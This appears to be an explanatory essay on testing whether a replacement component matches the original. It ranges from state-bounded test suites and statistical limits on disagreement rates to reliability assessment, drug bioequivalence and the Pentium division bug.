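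A tester can try only finitely many inputs, so knowing that a component is analytic doesn't help her by itself. The polynomial p is analytic and still passed her three tests. She needs a numerical bound, such as a maximum degree or a maximum slope.

### A limit on the number of states

For a component with state, the most useful number to know is the maximum number of states it could have. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently showed how to turn this limit into a finite list of tests that establishes total equivalence, a method engineers now call the W-method. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes each test as a sequence of inputs that takes the component to a chosen state, then some arbitrary inputs, then a sequence that reveals which state it has reached. If the replacement may have up to k more states than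 the original, the tester must try every possible middle sequence of up to k + 1 inputs.

Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the example of a coin-operated turnstile with two states and two inputs:

| State | Someone inserts a coin | Someone pushes the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | No response; the turnstile unlocks | Response "locked"; it stays locked |
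| Unlocked | No response; it stays unlocked | Response "free"; the person passes and it locks |

Before each test the tester resets the turnstile, which locks it. To reach the locked state she then does nothing, and to reach the unlocked state she inserts a coin. A push reveals the state, because the response is "locked" in one and "free" in the other. Suppose she knows that the replacement has at most two states, so k is 0. The middle part is then nothing, a coin or a push. Joining the parts in every way gives six sequences, but some of them repeat or merely begin a longer one. Three tests remain:

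- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

Suppose the replacement passes all three tests. It responds to a push with "locked" after a reset and with "free" after a coin, so it must have been in two different states. Since it has at most two, it has no others, and its response to a push always shows which one it was in. The last push in each test therefore shows which state the previous input left it in. After a reset and a push, the next push gets "locked", so the first push left the turnstile locked. After two coins, a push gets "free", so the second coin left it unlocked. After a coin and a push, the next push gets "locked", so the turnstile locked again after the customer went through. Both inputs therefore have the right effect in both states, and these eight inputs are enough to establish how the turnstile will respond to infinitely many possible sequences.

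The last push checks that the turnstile has locked again. The single test push, coin, coin, push tries each input once in each state, but a turnstile that stayed unlocked after the first customer would pass it and then let everyone else in free. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, calls this a transfer error, where the output is right but the next state is wrong, and shows that trying every transition once can miss such errors. The W-method catches this one with the test coin, push, push.

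Suppose the replacement has a third state, which it enters when the first customer passes. In that state it correctly responds "locked" to a push, but coins have no effect. This turnstile passes all three tests, but it keeps the second customer's money and stays locked. If the tester had allowed for one extra state, her list would have included the sequence coin, push, coin, push, which exposes the fault.

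Allowing for extra states is expensive. For the turnstile, each one doubles the number of tests:

| Extra states allowed | Tests | Time at one input a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 seconds |
| 1 | 6 | 22 seconds |
| 2 | 12 | 56 seconds |
| 10 | 3,072 | 11 hours |
| 20 | 3,145,728 | 2.3 years |

The number doubles because the turnstile has two inputs. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows at most in proportion to n²·i^(e+1), where n is the number of states in the original, i is the number of inputs and e is the number of extra states. Vaandrager and Melse mention a model of the FreeBSD 10.2 TCP server, software that manages network connections, which has 55 states and 13 inputs. Without the constant factor, the formula gives about 39,000 tests for no extra states, 511,000 for one and 6.6 million for two.

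Two extra states are very few for real software. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each yes-or-no variable a programmer adds can double the number of states. For the TCP server, that could mean 55 extra states, and the formula would then give more than 10^65 tests. Vaandrager and Melse are somewhat surprised that researchers have taken so much interest in a method whose main assumption a tester usually has no sensible way to justify.

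Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that any extra states are close by: every state of the replacement can be reached by a sequence that reaches one of the original's states, followed by at most k more inputs. They prove that the W-method's tests for k extra states also work under this assumption, which allows many more states. With k = 2, a replacement for the TCP server can have up to 9,309 states. The assumption does not cover the keypad controller with the secret twelve-digit sequence, because that controller's last hidden state is twelve keypresses away from a reset.

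Shorter test lists can lose this advantage. A method called SPYH produces five tests for the turnstile that, like the W-method's six, are guaranteed to find any fault in a replacement with up to three states. SPYH's tests use 20 inputs instead of 22, but they leave out the sequence coin, push, coin, push, which occurs when two customers pay and walk through one after the other. Vaandrager and Melse give a five-state turnstile that passes all five tests but responds wrongly to that sequence. The sequence is redundant only if the replacement has at most three states.

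In practice, the limit on the number of states may be little more than a guess. Chow's method begins with an estimate of the maximum number of states in the correct design, which he says takes human judgement, usually based on the design under test. He tried the method by hand on three systems, assuming each time that the correct version had as many states as the design. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, which revealed a subtle error that simpler methods could miss. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, which revealed eight errors. The trials show that the method finds faults, but not that the assumed number of states was right.

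Peleska (2008) accepts that finite memory makes every real device a finite-state system in principle, but notes that the resulting limit on the number of states is far too large for practical testing. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents.

The method also depends on a reliable reset. Xie and Dang, in *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components*, call this a common assumption in black-box testing, and they also assume the limit on states. Under both assumptions, they note, a tester can recover a component's internal structure or an equivalent one. But if the turnstile keeps a log that survives the reset and jams the lock when it is full, each test starts from a different state, and a thousand short tests may show nothing about how the turnstile will behave in the next one.

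Outputs also have to match exactly. Suppose the turnstile signals "locked" with a 400 Hz tone and "free" with a 440 Hz tone, and the tester accepts anything within 25 Hz. A 420 Hz tone would pass for either, so she could no longer use a push to identify the replacement's state. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that the W-method's guarantee can fail when testers judge outputs by similarity instead of equality. The guarantee holds again if the final inputs of each test separate the states more strongly, so that no response could pass for two different states.

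### A limit on program length

A program that computes x + 1 is the same length whether a tester tries one input or a million. A lookup table, which stores each input with its output, has to grow with the number of inputs it can answer. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) uses this difference to show when a component must be doing more than looking up stored answers.

He starts by working out how short a table can be. Suppose it has m entries in all, counting inputs and outputs separately, and a given entry i appears nᵢ times. The table is shortest if frequent entries have short codes, as common letters do in Morse code. But a program reading the table has to be able to tell where each code ends. For codes with lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, this requires that the sum of all the terms 2^(−lᵢ) be at most 1, a condition known as the Kraft–McMillan inequality. The best length for each code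 under this condition is log₂(m/nᵢ) bits, so the whole table takes at least

L = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) bits.

If the component passes enough tests that L exceeds the length of its program, the program cannot be a lookup table of this kind. Harwood's example is a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs are different, every nᵢ is 1 and L is m log₂ m, which reaches a million when m is about 63,000. Half of those entries are inputs, so about 31,500 correct answers rule out such a table.

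They do not show that the program is right on other inputs. Harwood says it may compute a different function that happens to agree with the expected one on the tests. The near-copy h has only one extra line, so it is about as short as the original and passes this check easily.

The result also depends on how strictly a lookup table is defined. Suppose a component answers yes or no to each whole number from 1 to 10,000, with half the answers yes. The formula gives a minimum of about 163,000 bits, most of it for storing the inputs. But a programmer could store only the answers, in order, in 10,000 bits, and most programmers would call that a lookup table too. A commenter on Harwood's post raised a similar problem with tables that first scramble or shorten the input, and suggested counting different outputs instead. Harwood agreed that the number of different outputs would be the limiting factor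 for ruling out any use of a table inside the program. Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters much, because calculating a function is in effect a very good way of compressing its table. It does matter to a tester, because a table that contains only the tested inputs will fail on the next one, while a rule may keep working.

The program's length has to include everything it can consult, because a program of a few thousand bits that fetches its answers from a remote database could pass any number of tests.

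A length limit, such as a million bits, leaves only finitely many candidate programs. If all of them always give an answer, some finite list of inputs is enough to distinguish any two that compute different functions. But no general method can produce such a list from the length limit. Such a method would let us decide whether any two of these programs are equivalent by running both on the list, and no general procedure can decide that.

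### Getting the facts from the design

Tests can refute most of these assumptions but cannot confirm them. If the turnstile responds to a push in two different ways after two different histories, it must have at least two states. But no finite number of responses can show that it has at most two, because Moore's larger machine could have produced them all. Similarly, one steep change in output between neighbouring inputs can refute a limit on slope, but a finite number of gradual changes cannot confirm the limit, because the output could still spike between the inputs tested.

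Evidence for a limit therefore has to come from something other than the tests, such as a circuit diagram, the source code or the specification of a memory chip. But a tester who has the complete designs of both components can often compare the designs directly, without needing a limit.

Engineers use formal equivalence checking to determine whether two digital circuits always produce the same outputs from the same inputs. *Complete Test Sets And Their Approximations* (Goldberg, 2018) gives an example with three inputs, each 0 or 1. One circuit computes "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" and the other computes "(x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₃)". To compare them, an engineer feeds the same three inputs to both and connects their outputs to another gate, which outputs 1 only when the two differ. The circuits are equivalent if no input makes this gate output 1.

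Without running the circuits, a computer can look for an input on which they differ. It writes each gate's rule as a logical formula, adds the condition that the last gate outputs 1, and passes these formulas to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true at once. If the solver finds such values, they include an input on which the circuits differ, which an engineer can then try on both. If it proves that none exist, the circuits agree on every input.

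With only three inputs, she could have tried all eight combinations. The solver analyzes the gates instead, so its running time need not double with each extra input. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, but a solver can prove two such adders equivalent if their internal structures are similar enough. However, no known method is quick for every pair of circuits, and multipliers like the one Dijkstra discussed are notoriously hard.

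Goldberg shows how the structure of a circuit can make some tests unnecessary. His example joins two circuits into one with nine wires, so there are 512 ways to assign a 0 or 1 to each wire. Most of these assignments break the rule of some gate and could never occur. His procedure starts from one assignment and finds a rule that it breaks. It then changes one wire at a time to repair the break, which produces new assignments to check. If every assignment it reaches breaks some rule, no input can make the last gate output 1. For this pair of circuits, the search ends after 21 assignments, which involve only five of the eight possible inputs.

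Those five inputs are a complete set of tests for this circuit, but not for a black box, which might still be wrong on one of the other three. Goldberg stresses that one cannot work out such a set from the table of inputs and outputs, and that a complete set for one circuit may be incomplete for another that computes the same function.

For circuits with memory, engineers usually pair up the memory cells of the two designs. They then check that whenever paired cells hold the same values, both circuits give the same output and store matching new values in each pair. If the circuits also start with matching values, their outputs will match for every sequence of inputs, however long. The engineers don't have to estimate the number of states, but they do need to see inside both circuits.

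### Programs in general

No similar procedure can work for all programs. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if some computable functions have a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property. Being the same function as f is such a property, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes f.

No algorithm can decide for every replacement whether it is equivalent to the original, even when the original only computes f(x) = x + 1. For any program P, we can build a replacement that takes a whole number x and runs P for x steps. It outputs 0 if P has finished by then and x + 1 otherwise. If P finished at step 48,211, for example, the replacement would be right for every smaller input and wrong from there on. The replacement always gives an answer, and it matches f on every input if and only if P never finishes.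 An algorithm that could decide whether any such replacement is equivalent to f could therefore decide whether any program ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but some pairs of programs are easy to prove equivalent, such as x + x and 2x. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. On a computer with finite memory, an algorithm could in principle settle the question by checking every state, but Peleska objects that there are far too many. Engineers who need a proof therefore often restrict how they write programs to make one possible, for example by forbidding loops with no fixed limit.

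### From the design to the device

A proof that two designs are equivalent does not show that the devices built from them are equivalent. A factory can build a faulty device from a correct design, and a compiler can introduce an error that was not in the source code. Chow applied his method only to designs, and said that checking whether an implementation matched its design would require other tests.

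Goldberg's five tests are enough only for a circuit wired as the design specifies. Suppose a factory makes a chip from the design "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃", but a defect permanently connects the x₁ wire to the power supply, so it always carries a 1. The chip then outputs x₃. The proof that the two designs are equivalent is still correct, but the chip gives the wrong answer when x₁ and x₂ are 0 and x₃ is 1. None of the five tests uses that input, so the chip passes them all.

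An engineer testing the chip therefore has to start from the ways chips fail. If she assumes that at most one wire is stuck at 0 or 1, four tests are enough for this design: 101, 011, 001 and 100, with the three inputs written in order. Any single stuck wire would change the output of at least one of these tests. She can work out the four tests from the design, but she needs evidence from the factory's experience with earlier chips to justify assuming that at most one wire is stuck. Two touching wires, or a part that fails only when hot, might still get past all four tests.

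## What does a long run of matching outputs show about how often two components differ?

Even without a known limit on a replacement's states or slope, a tester can estimate how often it differs from the original. She draws inputs at random, gives each one to both components and counts the mismatches. If she finds none, the replacement may still differ from the original on some inputs, but probably not often.

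### The rule of three

Let δ be the disagreement rate, the probability that the two components differ on a randomly drawn input. One random test misses the difference with probability 1 − δ. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so m tests all miss it with probability

(1 − δ)^m.

To find an upper limit on the difference rate δ with 95% confidence, the tester finds the δ at which m tests would have a 5% chance of all matching. Setting (1 − δ)^m = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives m·ln(1 − δ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small δ, ln(1 − δ) is close to −δ, so δ is about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

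After 3,000 matches, the tester can therefore put the disagreement rate below about 1 in 1,000. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most 5% of such runs would have no mismatches. This doesn't give the rate a 95% chance of being that low, because that chance also depends on what she knew beforehand. A component that runs ten times a second could be within this limit and still differ from the original every two minutes.

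Suppose a component accepts 2^64 inputs and a replacement is wrong on exactly one of them. At a billion tests a second, a tester can try 10^12 random inputs in about 17 minutes, with a chance of about 5 in 100 million (10^12/2^64) of hitting the bad one. If she doesn't hit it, the rule of three lets her claim an error rate below 3 in a trillion. That is true, but it would also be true of a replacement with as many as 55 million bad inputs. If users' inputs are random too, a user who runs the component a trillion times has the same chance of hitting the bad input, but an attacker who knows it can send it every time.

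*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) uses the same formula to compare programs written by large language models (LLMs). Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that a few hundred random tests are enough in practice because most real defects, including errors in edge cases, affect a sizable share of inputs. With 300 tests, a defect that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected about 5% of the time, but one that affects 0.1% goes undetected 74% of the time. Some real defects are much rarer. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

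### Independent tests and reliable comparisons

The formula applies only to independent tests. Suppose the tester takes 3,000 readings in 30 bursts of 100, and the readings within each burst are so alike that the components match on all of them or on none. She has in effect run 30 tests, so her limit is almost 10%, not 0.1%. Resetting the component before every test can also hide a fault, as with the keypad controller's secret sequence.

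Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that there are often good reasons to expect a program's successes and failures to be correlated, and that earlier work found that even small departures from independence can matter a lot. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses this by using a broader model that allows for dependence and reporting the most pessimistic conclusion that fits the evidence.

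The tester also needs a reliable way to compare outputs. If her comparison misses half of the differences, her limit doubles to 6/m. A worse error would be a script that mistakenly compares the original's output with itself, because it would report a match every time. If she thought beforehand that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of this error, a trillion matches should not lower that estimate, since the broken script would also produce them.

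When an assessor knows that failures occurred but not what kind they were, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends assuming the worst case. If there were two failures and two possible kinds, she calculates her confidence for each possibility (both of the first kind, both of the second, or one of each) and uses the lowest.

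### The operating distribution

A disagreement rate always refers to some distribution of inputs. If the users' inputs come from a different distribution than the tester's, her limit on the rate doesn't apply to the users.

Suppose a replacement dose calculator is wrong for every patient who weighs less than 1 kg and right for everyone else. A tester draws inputs from the records of a hospital that mostly treats adults, where one calculation in a million is for a baby that small. The disagreement rate is one in a million, so a test of a million inputs has a 37% chance of finding no mismatch. If a neonatal unit then adopts the calculator, and one in a hundred of its calculations is for a baby under 1 kg, the disagreement rate there is one in a hundred, although the program is the same. At 1,000 calculations a day, errors go from about one every three years to ten a day.

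The disagreement rate is the total frequency of all the inputs on which the components differ. So if no input is more than R times as common in use as in the tests, the disagreement rate in use is at most R times the rate in the tests. In this example R is 10,000. A tester who could justify an R of 10 would only have to multiply her limit by 10. But if users send even one input that could never have come up in her tests, no value of R is large enough.

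Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment and can vary considerably from one user to another. In 1993 they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is.

Testers often use inputs that don't come from real use. *Type-Directed Program Synthesis and Constraint Generation for Library Portability* (Collie, Ginsbach and O'Boyle, 2019) describes a tool that helps programmers switch from one numerical library to another without seeing the source code of either. The tool writes a program to imitate a library and accepts it if the outputs are approximately equal on a large set of random inputs. Collie and colleagues call this decision unsound and rely on a developer to approve each replacement. In Ravuri and Amarasinghe's experiments,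 a language model writes the test inputs. In both cases, the formula gives an upper limit on the disagreement rate only for the kind of inputs generated, and someone has to argue separately that real users' inputs are similar.

### Rare inputs can do the most harm

Even when test inputs come from the right distribution, a low disagreement rate doesn't guarantee that the replacement is safe. Suppose a device checks a nuclear reactor once a second and shuts it down in an emergency, which happens once in ten years and lasts a minute. A replacement that never shuts the reactor down will match the original on all but 60 of about 316 million readings, a disagreement rate of roughly 1 in 5 million. A tester who draws a million readings at random from those ten years has an 83% chance of seeing no difference between the two devices.

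For this reason, engineers usually specify such a system by its probability of failure on demand, which counts only the times when the system has to act. By that measure the useless replacement fails 100% of the time, and a single simulated emergency would expose it. The tester then has to determine whether her simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

The expected harm from an error is how often it occurs multiplied by what it costs. A replacement that is wrong once in 1,000 uses, at £1 per error, costs a tenth of a penny per use on average. One that is wrong once in a million uses, at £10 million per error, costs £10 per use, even though it errs a thousand times less often. The total harm also depends on the number of users. The division fault in Intel's early Pentium chips affected very few pairs of numbers, but a great many people owned the chip.

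### One failure in a billion hours

For some components, even an extremely low failure rate is too high. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so they don't consider the requirement unreasonable.

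If failures occur at a constant rate, the rule of three also works for hours of running. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years.

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation for a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it runs for an average of 10^10 hours before failing. Testing several copies at once shortens the expected wait for the first failure:

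| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

They also consider several ways to shorten the tests, such as running them faster than real time. If a component receives one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much.

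Another idea is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In data Butler and Finelli use, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the program for a long time again.

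Engineers can also have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. For much more reliable programs, no practical test could show whether failures are independent. If shared failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a tester who watched for a century would probably see none.

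Computers have become much faster since 1993, so these figures are no longer a fixed barrier. Butler and Finelli's requirement of about 30 billion failure-free hours for 95% confidence would take only about four months if 10,000 machines could each simulate flight at 1,000 times normal speed. But the simulator would have to generate the right inputs with the right frequencies, and the software that checks the outputs would have to recognise extremely rare errors. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini likewise say that doubts about the test equipment and how it judges outputs matter more as long simulated tests become feasible. They also reject the common reading that their earlier paper set a numerical ceiling on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

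Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini note that the protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ on demand, while a later reactor design called for 10⁻⁹. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate systems at its highest safety level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

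### Evidence from before the tests

A tester usually knows something about a component before testing it, but all these calculations ignore that knowledge. In Bayesian statistics, she starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as results come in, so her confidence can rest partly on evidence from before the tests.

Littlewood and Strigini model an assessor who begins with no view about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, she should assign probability t₀/(t₀ + t) to the system surviving another t hours. She should therefore give even odds on another t₀ hours, and would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more.

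They then consider someone who wants to be able to give a system a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, she reaches 50% after the test only if she already gave the system a 46% chance before it.

A good record of past projects doesn't easily justify such a strong belief. If a company's methods have produced a sufficiently reliable system in ten projects out of ten, and the assessor had no view about the methods beforehand, the chance of success next time is 11/12, or about 92%. A 92% chance leaves much more doubt than a requirement of 10⁻⁹ allows.

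When a component is a replacement, the original's record is another source of evidence. Regulators already rely on it. The US Food and Drug Administration approves some new medical devices by a simplified route if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) work out how much confidence such claims justify.

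An assessor states how confident she is that the new system, B, is no more likely than the old system, A, to fail on demand. She doesn't have to state a complete set of prior beliefs. Littlewood and colleagues consider every set that fits what she has stated and choose the one that makes B look worst after the tests. Suppose she knows that A fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90% confident that B is no worse. Before any tests, B's expected failure probability could be as high as 10.1%, because her stated beliefs leave a 10% chance that B is worse than A, and in the worst case it would then fail every time.

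Now suppose she is only 99% sure that A's failure probability is at most 0.001, and again 90% confident that B is no worse. Tests of B without a failure then have this effect:

| Failure-free tests of B | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

A few tests rule out the terrible versions of B, so the figure falls quickly at first. But it can never fall below 0.001, however many tests B passes. The assessor hasn't said how much better than 0.001 A might be, or how much B might improve on A, so the worst case is always that both are exactly at the limit. To get a figure below 0.001, she needs stronger evidence about A. If she can justify a 50% chance that A has no faults, 10,000 clean tests bring the figure down to 0.000037.

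Salako and Muhammad have since generalised this kind of worst-case calculation for a single system, and their formula gives a similar upper limit. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Before any tests, the worst-case chance that it will handle the next 1,000 demands correctly is 81%. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that chance rises to 90.1%, but further tests can never raise it above 90.5%.

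Littlewood and colleagues show that even an assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A is too optimistic if she uses her beliefs about A as her starting beliefs about B. In one example, A's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, and B then passes 100,000 tests. Updating the beliefs about A in the ordinary way gives B an expected failure probability of about 0.9 in 100,000, but the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000. The ordinary method gives some weight to versions of B that are as bad as the worst versions of A, and the tests soon rule these out. The most dangerous B is good enough to pass the tests but still bad enough to raise the expected failure probability, and nothing the assessor knows about A rules it out.

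Prior evidence doesn't always reduce the number of tests needed. In another of their examples, with c at 90%, B must pass 100,000 tests to support a failure probability of about 1.1 in 10,000. The ordinary formula supports that figure with 99% confidence after about 40,400 tests. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a worst-case average and the other is a confidence limit, but it suggests that a modest belief in the replacement helps a cautious assessor very little.

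The assessor also has to justify c. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a new component can meet its written specification more reliably than the old one and still make the system less reliable, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs. They think their mathematics also applies when a single component moves to a new environment, where the assessor has to judge whether the new environment is more demanding. Engineers misjudged this when they reused part of the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5.

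A replacement can fail less often than the original and still not match it. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, they may fail on completely different demands and so disagree on two in every 1,000. An operator who has learned to work around the original's failures will be unprepared for the replacement's, even if they are rarer.

### When finding no difference is evidence of equivalence

"We tested them and found no difference" is a very weak claim unless the tester also reports how large a difference she could have found. After 30 matches, the disagreement rate could still be almost 10%. So she should decide the highest disagreement rate she can tolerate before she starts, and then run enough tests to exclude anything higher. If she chooses the tolerance afterwards, she can always pick one large enough for the replacement to pass.

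This matters even more when outputs vary from one trial to the next and can't match exactly. The same pill produces different drug levels in the same person on different days, so researchers who compare a generic drug with the original have to compare averages. In an ordinary significance test, they assume that the averages are equal and look for strong evidence that they differ. A small, noisy study will usually fail to find such evidence, whether or not the drugs are the same. If failing to find a difference counted as success, a manufacturer could get approval more easily by running a worse study.

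The two one-sided tests procedure puts the burden of proof on the claim of equivalence rather than on the claim of a difference. Researchers first set a lower and an upper limit for the difference they can tolerate. They then test two hypotheses, each at the 5% level, one that the true difference is at or below the lower limit and the other that it is at or above the upper limit. They claim equivalence only if the data reject both. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the limits.

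For most generic drugs, the limits are 80% and 125%. Volunteers typically take both products on separate occasions, and researchers measure the total amount of drug that reaches the blood and its peak concentration. For each measure, they calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's. The limits look lopsided, but 1/0.8 is 1.25, so the result doesn't depend on which product they divide by which. Three invented studies show how this differs from looking for a significant difference:

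| Estimated ratio | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 80–125%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.91 to 1.06 | No | Yes |
| 1.02 | 0.76 to 1.37 | No | Not shown |
| 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.98 | Yes | Yes |

The estimated ratios of 1.02 and 0.98 are equally close to 1, but the 1.02 estimate is too imprecise to show anything. In the study with a ratio of 0.94, the drugs almost certainly differ, but by too little to matter under the rule. The whole interval must fit between the limits, so in practice the average has to be much closer to the original's than the limits themselves are. People sometimes misread the limits as allowing a generic to deliver 20% less drug than the original.

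How large a difference is tolerable depends on what the drug does in the body, not on statistics. For drugs where a small change in dose can be dangerous, the European Medicines Agency narrows the limits to about 90% and 111%.

The procedure also shows only that the averages are similar. A generic could deliver 40% more drug than the original to half of the volunteers and 29% less to the other half. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use for these ratios, the two effects cancel and the average ratio is 1. With 24 volunteers and no other source of variation, the confidence interval would run from about 0.89 to 1.13, so the generic would pass even though no volunteer received the same dose from both products.

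## How have replacements that passed their tests failed in use?

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 to succeed the 486. It divided numbers about twice as fast as the older chip but gave wrong results for a very small share of divisions. Intel tested the chip before selling it, but the fault still reached customers, and replacing the faulty processors cost the company $475 million.

### Five wrong entries in a table

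The 486 did long division in binary, producing one binary digit of the answer per step. The Pentium used a faster method called SRT, which produces two binary digits, or one base-4 digit, per step. The chip looks up each base-4 digit in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far. The digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so a later negative digit can correct one that was slightly too big.

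Later digits can correct only small errors, because together they add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 and so on, which comes to 2/3. Suppose the remainder is 2.6 times the divisor. A digit of 2 leaves 0.6, which the later digits can supply, but a digit of 0 leaves the full 2.6, which they can't. Five entries in the Pentium's table that should have been 2 were 0.

The best-known example comes from Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits. The correct value of 4,195,835/3,145,727 is 1.33382045, but a faulty Pentium gives 1.33373907. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes a simple check that multiplies the answer by 3,145,727 and subtracts the result from 4,195,835. The difference should be 0, but on a faulty Pentium it is 256.

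Five of the table's 2,048 entries were bad, but only about one in 9 billion divisions of random numbers gave a wrong answer. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, explains why. The divisor doesn't change during a division, so the chip stays in one column of the table and moves up and down it. It can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below, and only if it started from the very top of one of two regions further down, with several binary digits in the adding circuit all equal to 1. Edelman also gives a new proof of Coe and Tang's result that an error can occur only if the divisor has 1s in the fifth to tenth places after the binary point. (In binary, 3,145,727 is 10 followed by twenty 1s.) Even then, the first eight base-4 digits of the answer are always right, so the error is never more than about 0.00005 when both numbers are between 1 and 2.

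Intel blamed a script that had left out a few entries when copying the table into the chip. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the circuit under a microscope and doubts this explanation. He found 16 missing entries, all exactly where a mathematical mistake would put them. No division ever reaches 11 of them. The adding circuit rounds down, so the designers had to lower some boundaries in the table by 1/8. They seem to have lowered one that should have stayed unchanged.

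The Pentium also had a built-in test circuit that read the whole table and compared a checksum of its contents with the expected value. The faulty table passed because it held exactly what Intel had meant it to hold. Even a test that tries every input will miss a mistake that is also in the expected answers.

### How Nicely found it

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) on several computers at once. As a check, he calculated each reciprocal by two methods and compared results between machines. On 4 October 1994 he noticed that the totals from a Pentium and a 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain. He traced the difference to a single pair of primes and found that the Pentium got 1/824633702441 wrong.

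He first suspected his compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, because he had traced other wrong results to a bug in it over the summer. He then got the same error on a second Pentium with a different motherboard, and in two other programs. A 486 with the same kind of internal data connection gave the right answer. On 22 October he tried a third Pentium, on display in an office-supply shop, and got the error there too, which left only the processor to blame. Intel's engineers had found the fault in their own tests some months before but hadn't announced it.

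Nicely's project did so many divisions that it had a chance of triggering the fault, and he could notice it by comparing the results with those from a 486. A large number of tests could still miss the fault if none used the right inputs. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), from the makers of the mathematics program Mathematica, reports that the large set of tests they run on every version had not produced one natural occurrence of the fault.

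### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

Intel estimated that an average user would encounter a Pentium error once every 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. IBM also made a competing processor, so it stood to gain from a higher error rate.

Intel's and IBM's estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, mostly because they assumed different numbers of divisions a day. Intel assumed 1,000. IBM assumed that a spreadsheet user's machine would calculate for 15 minutes a day at about 4,700 divisions a second, or 4.2 million divisions a day. This accounts for a factor of 4,200. The remaining factor of 90 comes from the chance of an error in each division, which Intel put at one in 9 billion and IBM at one in 100 million.

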